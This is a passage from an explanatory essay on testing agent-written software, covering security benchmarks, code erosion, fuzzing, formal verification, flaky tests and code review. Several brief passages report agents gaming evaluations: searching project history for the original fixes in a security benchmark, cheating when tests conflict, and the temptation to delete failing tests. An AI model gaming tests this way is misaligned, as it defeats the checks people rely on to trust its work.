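Repairing faults along the way doesn't help enough. Butler and Finelli took the program whose failure rate fell to 0.08% after six repairs and assumed that the rate would keep falling at the same pace. Reaching the target would then require removing 23 bugs, and finding the last of them would take about 340,000 years. A correction library would take just as long to include a test for that bug, because each test is added only after a fault has appeared.

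Reliability is easier to measure for software that receives few inputs and processes them quickly. If the system receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, Butler and Finelli's formula gives 16 days of testing instead of a million years. A monthly payroll run is closer to this case than a flight control system. But the team also has to know the right answer for every test, and Butler and Finelli note that checking an answer often takes longer than running the program. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, concludes that measuring reliability is possible in at least one meaningful case but unlikely to be practical in every case.

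When testing can't show that software is as reliable as required, Littlewood and Strigini suggest designing the surrounding system to depend less on it. Under guidelines for the British nuclear industry at the time, designers could never assume that safety software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, so they added separate safety mechanisms. A payroll program can apply the same idea by holding any unusually large payment until a person approves it.

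## Which faults does the library miss, and what else catches them?

A correction library is built from the complaints of people who were trying to use the software. They don't attack it, most never read its code, and they meet only the situations that come up while they play or work. Other methods can find many of the faults these people miss, though each method also misses some kinds of faults.

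### Code that works but isn't secure

Suppose players of the platform game can upload levels they have built, and a flaw lets an attacker upload a file that overwrites one of the server's own programs. Players whose levels work have nothing to report, and the attacker won't report the flaw. The library may therefore gain tests that uploading works but none that it is safe.

To measure how often agents leave such holes, researchers run functional tests, which check that the code does its job, and security tests, which attack the same code. In *BaxBench*, Vero, Mündler and colleagues (2025) had 11 models write web backends, the parts of applications that run on a server. Experts then tried to break in and succeeded with about half of the programs that worked. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced SusVibes, a benchmark built from features that human programmers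 had first written with a security hole and later repaired. Endor Labs, which sells security tools, extended SusVibes and reran it on newer models. It had to add a check for cheating because some agents searched the project's history for the original repair.

In the most recent study, *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) turned 150 real vulnerabilities into 450 tasks, from filling in one function to rebuilding a large part of a project. The instructions never mentioned security.

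| Benchmark by | Date | Tasks | Worked | Worked and was secure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vero and colleagues | February 2025 | 392 | 60% (OpenAI o1) | 35% (OpenAI o3-mini) |
| Zhao, Wang and colleagues | December 2025 | 186 | 57% (Claude 4 Sonnet) | 11.8% (Claude 4 Sonnet) |
| Endor Labs | March 2026 | 200 | 62.6% (GPT-5.4) | 17.3% (GPT-5.4) |
| Wu and colleagues | October 2026 | 450 | 91.3% (best of six models) | 25.1% (Claude Fable 5) |

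These benchmarks show that passing functional tests is weak evidence that code is secure. But their figures don't mean that three quarters of all agent-written code is insecure, because most of the tasks come from places where programmers had already made a security mistake, and Wu and colleagues favoured the hardest ones. *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (Al Mamun and Uddin, 2026) gave Claude Sonnet 5.5 descriptions of relevant weaknesses and used tests to guide repairs. On 119 short programming tasks, the model's code was both working and secure 92.1% of the time.

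One of the failures shows how a careful agent can miss a security flaw. Kimi K3 had to write a feature that imports data from an uploaded archive. It wrote its own test program, found and fixed a problem with corrupt archives, and ended up with 33 checks. The code passed all 14 hidden functional tests but failed all four security tests, because the agent had used a file reader that executes instructions hidden in the uploaded text. The agent's own checks missed this because it had written them to test importing and hadn't considered attacks.

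The agents did best on memory errors, such as writing past the end of a list, where 34.3% of attempts worked and were secure. They did worst on leaks of private information, at 0.7%. A programmer can see from the code that a list needs a bounds check, but the rule for which players may see an email address isn't in the code, so somebody who knows the policy has to write it down. The team can then add a test that logs in as one player and requests another player's email address.

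A general reminder can also help. When Wu and colleagues added one sentence asking for secure code, GPT-5.6 Sol's share of solutions that both worked and were secure rose from 24.7% to 46.2%, and it completed almost as many tasks as before. DeepSeek V4 Pro gained only about one percentage point. Every model still scored near its lowest on information leaks.

Security measures can break features that people need. In one of Al Mamun and Uddin's examples, to block an attack through a browser's language setting, a model accepted only one language at a time, which also rejected ordinary browsers that list several. Newer BaxBench figures in *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026) show the same trade-off. A prompt that named the likely weaknesses raised the share of secure, working programs from 56.1% to 68.6%, but the share that worked, secure or not, fell from 86.2% to 80.9%.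 A correction library can reject a security fix that brings back an old complaint.

Like other tests, security tests check only the cases they include, so when one attack fails, a different one may still succeed. Some security holes also cause no crash or error that a tool could detect. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) compared four ways of using language models to look for bugs of this kind, which break a program's unwritten rules, and found that the simplest methods worked best.

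### Code that becomes harder to change

The bridge test gives the same result whether the physics code is 40 tidy lines or 400 tangled ones. Players also can't see the difference until changes take longer and break more.

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) measured this decline by having agents extend their own programs. It has 36 problems with 196 stages in total. In one problem, the agent writes a tool that searches Python code. Later stages add other programming languages and more complicated searches, so an agent that wrote every function to handle only Python has to rewrite most of the tool. The instructions describe only what the program should do, and the agent starts each stage with a fresh context.

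One of the two measures of quality is erosion, the share of a program's complexity that sits in very complicated functions. Each function gets a weight of

C × √L,

where C is the number of independent paths through the function and L is its number of lines. Erosion is the share of the total weight in functions with more than 10 paths. Suppose a program has one function with 16 paths and 100 lines, and four with 4 paths and 25 lines each. The large function weighs 160 and the small ones 20 each, so erosion is 160/240, or 67%. The other measure, verbosity, is the share of lines that are duplicates or match known wasteful patterns.

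| | Agents' programs | 473 human-written projects |
|---|---|---|
| Average erosion | 68% | 34% |
| Average verbosity | 44% | 19% |
| Share in which erosion rose over time | 77% | 53% |

None of the 15 models solved a whole problem. GPT-5.5 did best, passing every test in 14.8% of the stages, or 28.1% without counting the tests from earlier stages. The average cost of a stage more than doubled between the start and the end of a problem.

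Orlanski and colleagues also report that erosion grew about five times as fast per step in the agents' programs. This comparison is harder to interpret than the averages because the steps aren't alike. An agent's step was a new set of requirements, while a human step was the gap between two randomly chosen changes in a project's history, which could cover any amount of work.

Telling the agents to avoid bad habits gave them a better start but in most cases didn't stop the decline. With such a prompt, GPT-5.5's average erosion fell from 49% to 21%, but the share of stages it passed fell from 14.8% to 9.2%.

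Measuring the code while the agent works has a larger effect. In *Metrics-in-the-Loop*, Chapados, Gagné and Dziri (2026) wrote a program that lists the functions an agent has just changed that have more than six paths. The agent sees the list before it continues. Another version lists changed lines that the agent's own tests never run. A control group received the same instructions after each change but no measurements.

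The researchers tried this with four models on three benchmarks. On SlopCodeBench's problems, complexity reports nearly eliminated erosion, cutting it from 43% in the control group to under 1% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, and from 70% to under 1% for GPT-6 Luna. They could lower Claude Haiku 5.5's erosion only a little, because the reminder alone had already brought it down to about 5%. Reports on untested lines did not reduce erosion, and on these problems they raised it for three of the four models.

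Much of the improvement came from splitting large functions, which improves the score even if the program is no simpler. When the researchers merged single-use helper functions back into the code that called them, 8% to 18% of the difference remained for three of the models. The total number of branches in those models' programs still fell by 14% to 21%, so some of the simplification was real.

The simpler programs were no more correct. With both reports, the share of hidden tests passed on SlopCodeBench changed by −1.7 percentage points (95% interval −3.6 to +0.1). Chapados and colleagues expect simpler code to help in larger, longer projects, which is plausible, but they haven't shown it.

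In *Maintainability sensors for coding agents* (2026), a programmer's account of building an internal dashboard, changing how users pick a date range meant editing more than 40 files. The agent was allowed to raise a complexity limit when a rewrite wasn't worthwhile, and it did so often, although it suggested good rewrites when pressed. A limit on function length led it to split screens into ever smaller parts that passed long lists of values to each other. A review by a language model with detailed instructions on program structure was more useful, and found that the agent had written nearly the same code three times.

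A correction library can't detect tangled code, but it makes untangling safer. An agent that splits up the physics code can run the bridge test to check that the hero still stays on the bridge.

### Inputs that nobody has tried

A test that passed yesterday will usually pass today unless somebody has changed the code it runs. Rerunning it helps catch faults introduced by such changes, but it is a poor way to find faults that were already there. Luu asks whether running one test a thousand times in a day is more likely to find a bug than running a thousand different tests in the same machine time.

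Luu's answer comes from Centaur, where most of the testing machines ran new, randomly generated tests. The company had about 20 designers and 20 test engineers, didn't review code by default, and shipped fewer than one significant user-visible bug a year. Random tests don't fully explain that record, because Centaur also had about as many testers as designers, and processors are unlike games. Luu has since used random testing on many kinds of software and says it has worked on all of them. Other programmers who tried it on Luu's advice found bugs immediately, and two of them also found faults in the major browsers and the HTML specification.

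An agent can write a fuzzer with little effort. Luu finds that on most projects such a fuzzer turns up real, often serious bugs within minutes. But as of June 2026, the fuzzers that models wrote missed basic cases that a person would include even in a hurry. The models were bad at deciding how to vary the inputs. When Luu told them what to vary, they still failed to combine the variations sensibly.

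Many faults appear only when several conditions occur together. Suppose the hero falls only if the player pauses the game during a jump while the bridge is turning. If each condition occurs independently in 1% of random sessions, all three occur together in one session in a million on average. A fuzzer that deliberately creates each condition independently in half of its sessions will produce all three in one session in eight on average. At present, a person usually has to know that pausing, jumping and turning bridges are worth combining.

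A fuzzer can detect a crash or a broken rule, which is one more reason to widen corrections into rules. It can't detect that a level is dull. When it finds a fault, the input that caused the fault can go into the library as an ordinary test.

### Rules that must always hold

Some rules matter so much that testing a large sample of inputs isn't enough. Formal verification proves mathematically that a program obeys a rule for every input in a stated range, without trying the inputs one by one.

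To prove that the hero is never inside a wall, a prover first shows that the rule holds when the game starts. It then shows that if the rule holds at one moment, it holds at the next, whatever the player presses. The rule therefore holds after any sequence of button presses, including all 2^360 sequences that fit into one second.

Such proofs used to take experts years, but language models can now write many of them. It does little harm here if a model makes things up, because a small program called a proof checker rejects any invalid proof and the agent has to try again (Kleppmann, 2025, *Prediction*).

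Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes the largest effort so far, a collaboration with the company Theorem. Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries, collections of code that other programs use. The team started from existing fuzz tests, small programs that feed data to a library, and Claude proved that they never crash. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 of these programs and all inputs under 64 megabytes.

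OpenNET (2026), a Russian technology news site, reports that the proofs run to about 180 million lines. While writing them, Claude found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, and it prepared fixes. One of the bugs was a memory error in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files.

The guarantee is narrower than "these libraries have no bugs":

- It covers only the parts of a library that the fuzz tests use.
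- It rules out crashes, memory errors and failed internal checks, but a library that calmly returns the wrong answer satisfies it.
- It applies to a mathematical model of Linux on RISC-V, a type of processor that is much less common than the x86 chips in most PCs and servers.

The restriction to RISC-V may not last long. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a checked proof for a complete x86 program, although x86 is harder to model.

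A longer-lasting limit is that somebody has to state the right rule. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, write that a checked proof establishes only what its model and specification describe. For example, a game in which the hero can't move at all still obeys the rule about walls. Their employer sells verification services, but they are arguing against an enthusiastic claim for the technique. An engineer at Anthropic had asked Claude Opus 5.5 to translate a program into formal logic, which led to 16 bug fixes. Tolmach and Klaus welcome the fixes but say that such an exercise doesn't show whether the program is correct.

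For most teams, this makes formal verification best suited to small, stable parts with clear rules. A payroll program's overtime calculation is a good candidate, but a level that changes every night isn't, because each change to the code may require a new proof.

### Failures that appear only in real use

Some faults appear only with a real player's old laptop, slow connection or three-year-old saved game. A staged release limits the damage from these faults by giving the new version to a small share of users first. If crashes, complaints or delays rise in that group, the team puts those users back on the old version. Otherwise it gradually extends the release. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) calls this standard practice in software engineering, and *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) describes systems that return to the old version automatically when a measurement crosses a set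 limit.

Releasing a new version to a small group first can easily miss a rare fault. Suppose the game has 20,000 sessions a day, and a new fault crashes one session in a thousand. If 1% of sessions (200 a day) use the new version, the chance of seeing at least one crash on the first day is 18% (1 − 0.999^200). At 10%, the chance is 86%, but ten times as many players are exposed. If a game has only 50 players, its developers will learn little from a release of either size.

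Monitoring also has to measure something that would reveal the fault. A crash is easy to notice, but wrong overtime pay looks like any other payment until an employee checks it. For the game, the team might track how many players give up on each level and check the bridge if that number suddenly rises on level two.

Going back to the old version doesn't undo what the new one has already done. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) makes this point about AI agents that update themselves, and it applies equally to a payroll program that has already paid the wrong amounts. The paper suggests running a risky update in "shadow mode". The new payroll version would calculate everyone's pay alongside the old one, but only the old version would send money, and somebody would examine every difference. The paper also recommends deciding in advance what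 will stop a trial release and who has the authority to stop it. That matters when an agent loop releases new versions overnight, because nobody may be watching.

### Whether the game is any good

No test can measure whether a game is fun. A test can check that a jump still matches the one a player approved, but it can't show whether a different jump would be better. Even 500 approved details don't guarantee an enjoyable game. A level may drag because of how its parts fit together, even if every enemy behaves as requested.

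Agents that exercise the software can offer some useful opinions, but games improved more with human feedback in the comparison by Huang and colleagues.

People therefore still have to play the game, and some of them should be new to it. A developer who has crossed the bridge many times knows when it turns and no longer notices that the level gives players no warning.

One player's taste is weak evidence, so for important changes the team can have several people play both versions without telling them which is new. If 15 out of 20 prefer the new jump, that is unlikely to be luck, since at least 15 would choose it only about 2% of the time if they had no real preference. Other players may still have different preferences. The result also doesn't explain why these players liked the new jump, so the team still has to ask them, and some of their answers will be new corrections for the library.

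## What does the library cost in machines and human attention as it grows?

A correction library takes more machine time to run as it grows, even when people make corrections at a steady rate, because each test runs on every later version. If a team adds five tests a day and each takes five seconds, the library has 1,825 tests after a year, and one machine needs about two and a half hours to run them all. An agent loop that produces 175 changes a day, as Yegge's did on Wyvern, would then need about 18 machines running around the clock to run every test on every change. After another year it would need twice as many.

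A team can rent more machines more easily than it can find more people to investigate false failures, choose between contradictory corrections and notice new faults.

### Three months of old tests

Centaur, the chip designer where Luu worked until 2013, is an extreme example of keeping old tests. By the time Luu left, the full set took three months to run. A fifth of Centaur's roughly 1,000 machines ran old tests, and if they did nothing else, one complete pass used about 50 years of machine time.

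Nobody could wait three months to make a change, so engineers first ran a much shorter list of tests that took about ten minutes. Centaur bought the fastest machines available for this list and ran them above their rated speed. The other tests ran continuously in the background. One or two engineers sorted the new failures, rejecting false alarms and repairing the test generators that had caused them.

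This arrangement catches some regressions late. If only one old test can detect a fault, and that test runs once every three months, the fault goes unnoticed for six weeks on average. A loop running at Wyvern's pace would merge nearly 8,000 more changes in that time.

It's hard to tell how much the old tests contributed to Centaur's record of fewer than one significant bug a year. Luu thinks Centaur probably differed most from an ordinary software company in its test engineers, who spent whole careers on testing. Luu estimates that testing took roughly 55% of the company's effort, including the 10% of its time when everyone looked for bugs instead of adding features.

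Centaur's tests also differed from human corrections. A processor has to run programs written for an existing instruction set, so a correct test from ten years ago is usually still correct, whereas a game designer can change any jump and make its old test wrong. Programs also generated nearly all of Centaur's tests, while a correction library holds what people complained about. Luu's success with random testing on other kinds of software is good evidence for generating new tests, but weaker evidence about how long to keep old ones.

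### Choosing which tests to run

Test selection means running only the tests that a change could affect, as TDAD's list of relevant tests allows. *How To Manage Flaky Tests in your CI Workflows*, a guide from the makers of the build tool Mill, points out that a team also sees fewer false failures from tests unrelated to its work.

The risk is that the record of which tests depend on which files is incomplete. Suppose the moving bridge takes its speed from a level file that the record leaves out. If an agent doubles the speed in that file and the hero falls through the bridge again, the outer program will skip the test that would have caught it.

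A team can limit the damage by running the selected tests before each merge and the whole library every night. When an old test fails overnight, the outer program can find the responsible change by running that test on the version halfway through the day's changes, then halfway through whichever half contains the break, until one change remains. With 175 changes, this takes at most eight runs of a single test. The method depends on the test giving the same result each time it runs on the same code.

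### When correct code fails

Suppose a library has 2,000 tests, and each fails falsely 0.1% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that they all pass on correct code is

0.999^2000 ≈ 0.135,

or about 13.5%. The average run contains two false failures. For 95% of runs to pass, each test could fail falsely only about once in 39,000 runs.

Rerunning the whole library until everything passed would take 7.4 attempts on average. Rerunning only the failed tests takes far less machine time. A test with a 0.1% false failure rate has a one-in-a-million chance of failing twice in a row, so about 99.8% of correct versions would pass by the second attempt.

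A second attempt also lets real faults through. If the hero falls on one crossing in ten, a single run of the bridge test rejects the faulty version 10% of the time. If the outer program accepts a pass on the second attempt, it rejects that version only 1% of the time. A better way to investigate an occasional failure is to run the test 100 times each on the versions before and after the change. If the test fails ten times after the change and never before it, the change is very probably responsible. At five seconds a run, the comparison takes one machine about 17 minutes.

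On its testing blog, Google reports that about 63,000 of its 4.2 million tests, or 1.5%, had a flaky run in one week. This suggests that a team can often trace flaky runs to a limited group of tests. Google also warns that the randomness may be in the product itself, in which case ignoring the test means ignoring a real bug. When a reader asked how often this happened, Google (2016) replied that it kept no accurate count.

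Investigating false failures takes time even in a well-staffed project. *Cost of Flaky Tests in Continuous Integration* examined five years of records from a commercial project with 30 developers and a million lines of code. Flaky tests took up at least 2.5% of the developers' productive time, the equivalent of three quarters of a full-time job.

Agents may write more flaky tests than people do. Jhanglani, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Test Presence*, searched Python test files for code patterns that often cause flakiness, such as random numbers, fixed delays and reading from disk. They found 0.41 such patterns per file in agents' pull requests and 0.30 in people's. These counts come from analyzing the code, and many tests that open a file never fail falsely, so the difference in actual flakiness could be larger or smaller.

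The best time to catch a flaky test is before it can block anyone. One of Google's readers described running every new test in a loop for a week before adding it to the required checks. One machine can run a five-second test about 5,000 times in a night. If the test fails falsely 0.1% of the time, those runs have a better than 99% chance of revealing it. An agent can then fix the random seed, or make the test count frames instead of seconds.

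### Quarantine

A quarantined test still runs, but its failures no longer block a change, so the team can keep working while somebody looks for the cause. Trunk's *Eradicating Flaky Tests*, a guide from a company that sells tools for this purpose, recommends treating every quarantined test as unfinished work, since the backlog otherwise keeps growing. It also recommends a "never quarantine" mark for tests of critical behaviour.

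When a test in a correction library is quarantined, a fault somebody complained about can return without stopping a release. Automatic quarantine can also let a new fault past the merge check. If an agent's change makes the hero fall on one crossing in three, the bridge test looks flaky, and a tool that quarantines flaky tests may let the change through. The outer program should therefore compare the test's results on the old and new versions before quarantining it. Each quarantined test also needs a named person who must repair it or propose retiring it by a set date.

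### Corrections that disagree

Suppose one player complains that a boss takes too long to kill, and an agent adds a test that the boss has at most 100 units of health. Months later, another player finds the same boss too easy, and a second test requires at least 150 units. No version of the game can pass both tests. An agent told to make everything pass has to give up or cheat, and Zhong and colleagues found that many agents cheat.

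The game version and the player's words stored with each test may resolve the conflict. In the version the first player used, each shot did 5 units of damage, so a boss with 100 units of health took 20 shots to kill. A designer has since raised the damage to 10. The first player wanted a fight of no more than 20 shots, and the second wants one of at least 15. A single test that requires between 15 and 20 shots satisfies both. Without the stored versions and words, the two tests would look like opposite opinions about the boss's health.

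A test's origin can also show that the test is stricter than the complaint behind it. Suppose a player complained that the hero couldn't reach a ledge, so an agent set the jump height to three tiles and added a test for exactly that height. If the designer later raises the jump to four tiles, the test fails even though the hero can still reach the ledge. The agent can propose testing whether the hero reaches the ledge instead, and a person can approve the change after reading one sentence.

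Some disagreements remain even after everyone understands them, and the person responsible for how the product should behave has to settle these. In a game, that is usually the designer. For a payroll program, it may be someone who knows the employment contracts. The coding agent shouldn't decide, because removing the test is the easiest way for it to finish its task. The newest complaint shouldn't win automatically either, since the player who made it may know nothing about the earlier complaint.

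Mill describes a similar conflict between teams. The team that owns a test benefits from it, while other teams lose time when it fails on correct code. A blocked team has a reason to want the test removed, so it shouldn't approve the removal. Agents can speed up the decision by preparing both complaints and a short recording of each version.

A team has good reason to retire a test in four situations:

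- The feature no longer exists.
- The person responsible has decided against the behaviour the test requires.
- A broader test covers the same complaint. To check this, an agent can put the old fault back and see whether the broader test fails.
- Nobody can make the test repeatable, and the person responsible accepts the risk or has a better check.

A long record of passing isn't by itself a good reason to retire a test. The test may cover code that nobody has changed for two years, and it may be the only one that would fail if someone changed that code and broke it. If the test is slow, the team can move it to the nightly run. When the team does retire a test, it should keep the original complaint and the reason for retiring the test, or an agent may later find the complaint elsewhere and write the same test again.

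### Fewer complaints

If people sent 30 corrections in January and 15 in April, the software may have improved, or people may have spent less time checking it.

Silence from users is particularly weak evidence that software is working. In a quick, order-of-magnitude analysis, Luu had agents match support tickets to major incidents in which a feature or the whole site stopped working for everyone who tried to use it. There was typically about one ticket for every 200 people affected. At that rate, if people report faults independently, a fault that affects 100 people will go unreported about 61% of the time. Luu expects far fewer reports per affected user for minor faults.

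A team can measure how carefully people are looking by planting faults on purpose. Suppose it plants 20 faults in a copy of the game, and testers catch 12 of them and also report 30 real faults. They found 60% of the planted faults. If real faults are equally easy to spot, the 30 are also about 60% of the total, so there were about

30 ÷ (12/20) = 50

real faults to find, and about 20 remain undiscovered. Repeating the exercise in April can separate the two explanations for the drop in corrections.

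| | Real faults reported | Planted faults caught | Estimated real faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 30 | 12 of 20 | 50 |
| April, if the software improved | 15 | 12 of 20 | 25 |
| April, if people looked less carefully | 15 | 6 of 20 | 50 |

With only 20 planted faults, chance has a large effect. Finding 12 of them is compatible with a true detection rate from about 36% to 81%, which puts the number of real faults between 37 and 83. Even a drop from 12 to 6 could be chance, so the team should repeat the exercise before concluding that its testers are tired.

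A bigger problem is the assumption that planted and real faults are equally easy to spot. If testers catch 60% of the planted faults but only 30% of the real ones, the January game had 100 real faults instead of 50. The library can supply realistic faults to plant, since an agent can undo old repairs in the test copy. But somebody already noticed each of those faults once, so they are probably easier to spot than unreported ones, and the estimate will be too low.

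The copy with planted faults must never reach ordinary users, and the testers shouldn't be people who remember the original complaints. Looking for planted faults also takes up some of the attention the exercise is meant to measure, so it makes sense to run it every few months instead of every week.

### People who review code

Many teams spend much of their attention reviewing code. At Meta, the number of changes per developer rose by 51% in a year and the lines of code per change by 106%, according to Houck (2026) in *What are code reviews even for?*, so each developer produced about three times as much code. The share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell.

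LeadDev's AI Code Review Report 2026 surveyed 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe. CodeRabbit, which sponsored the report, sells AI code review and so benefits if companies worry about review capacity. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports that 45% of respondents named review capacity as the single biggest bottleneck in delivering software. Developers at 82% of respondents' organizations still reviewed most or all AI-generated code by hand before merging it. But 58% of respondents said they understood the intent of such code without understanding every detail, and another 11% said they mostly checked that it ran and passed its tests. Reviewers in either group can miss a weak test.

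A larger study had similar results, though it also has commercial ties, since most of its authors work at Microsoft, whose subsidiary GitHub sells AI code review. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 2,590 developers at a large software company. Of those asked whether review drained them mentally more than it did before AI-assisted coding, 56% agreed and 24% disagreed. About a third said that, at least half the time, they reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted to. Fewer than one in ten of the people invited took part, and those who find review exhausting may have been more willing to answer.

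AI reviewers haven't clearly solved the problem. Most respondents said AI had made their reviews faster and better, but those who used it reported slightly more difficulty keeping up with the volume than those who didn't, probably because overloaded people are more likely to try such tools.

### The dispute over unread code

Luu argues that people are much worse at finding faults by reading code than by testing it. Centaur normally skipped code review, but Luu recalls that a group there once read all the code together as an experiment and found only a handful of bugs. Luu estimates that typical software companies, which rely on review, ship perhaps a thousand times as many bugs per person as Centaur did. Luu is therefore comfortable shipping agent-written code that nobody has read, if it has been tested well enough.

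The group reading is limited evidence about agent-written code, because Centaur's code had already been tested exceptionally heavily. Luu's condition is also hard to meet. Luu warns that when agents ship hundreds of changes a day, anything the tests don't constrain gets worse quickly.

StrongDM goes further. It forbids people to review code and relies on its scenarios instead. McCarthy traces this confidence to late 2024, when models working for long periods began to build on correct work instead of accumulating errors. The erosion that Orlanski and colleagues measured in 2026 counts against this, at least for the structure of the code.

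Ronacher wants to be able to explain a system under pressure without first asking an agent what it does, and finds that agents working unattended tend to add a local defence for each failure instead of making the failure impossible. Suppose a saved game lacks its level number. One agent makes the loading code assume level one, and another then adds code to handle the strange scores that result. A better repair would stop the game from saving such a file. The tests may pass either way, but each added defence makes the code harder to understand.

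Ronacher has successfully used a loop to translate a program into another language, and thinks loops also suit performance experiments and security scanning. The results of these jobs are either easy to check or don't need maintenance.

Much of this disagreement is about the purpose of review. Luu counts the bugs that reach users, and strong testing may well do better than reading code on that measure. Ronacher wants people to understand the system, and a passing test doesn't provide that understanding. One developer Newman and colleagues interviewed hesitated to let an agent do all the reviewing because reading changes was the main way to know what was happening in the product.

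Review also affects who is accountable for the result. Stanford Law School argues that StrongDM's approach upends how people assign responsibility for software, and that existing regulation isn't ready for it. LeadDev asked who is accountable when one agent writes the code, another reviews it and an automated system merges it. Of the respondents, 48% chose the person who requested the change and 14% chose the person who approved it.

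Osmani (2026), in *Software Factories, Light and Dark*, takes a position in between. Osmani would leave a loop unattended only if its results are easy to check and the check is hard to fake, as with a nightly job that fixes a single bad habit in the code and submits a small change. For logins, billing and interfaces that other companies' software depends on, Osmani wants a person to read the code. Osmani describes how Dex Horthy, co-founder of HumanLayer, ran an automated operation for about four months without anybody reading the code. It ended in a major failure that took painstaking manual debugging to trace. The tests didn't prevent that failure, though one project can't show that unread code always ends this way.

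CodeRabbit handles its own code in a similar way. Its chief executive, Harjot Gill, told Kerner that most low-risk changes ship without human review. The company tracks the defects each engineer introduces, and engineers who ship risky changes without asking for a review must have their changes reviewed until their record improves. A team can apply that rule only if it counts the defects that reach users, and 22% of LeadDev's respondents said their organizations count them.
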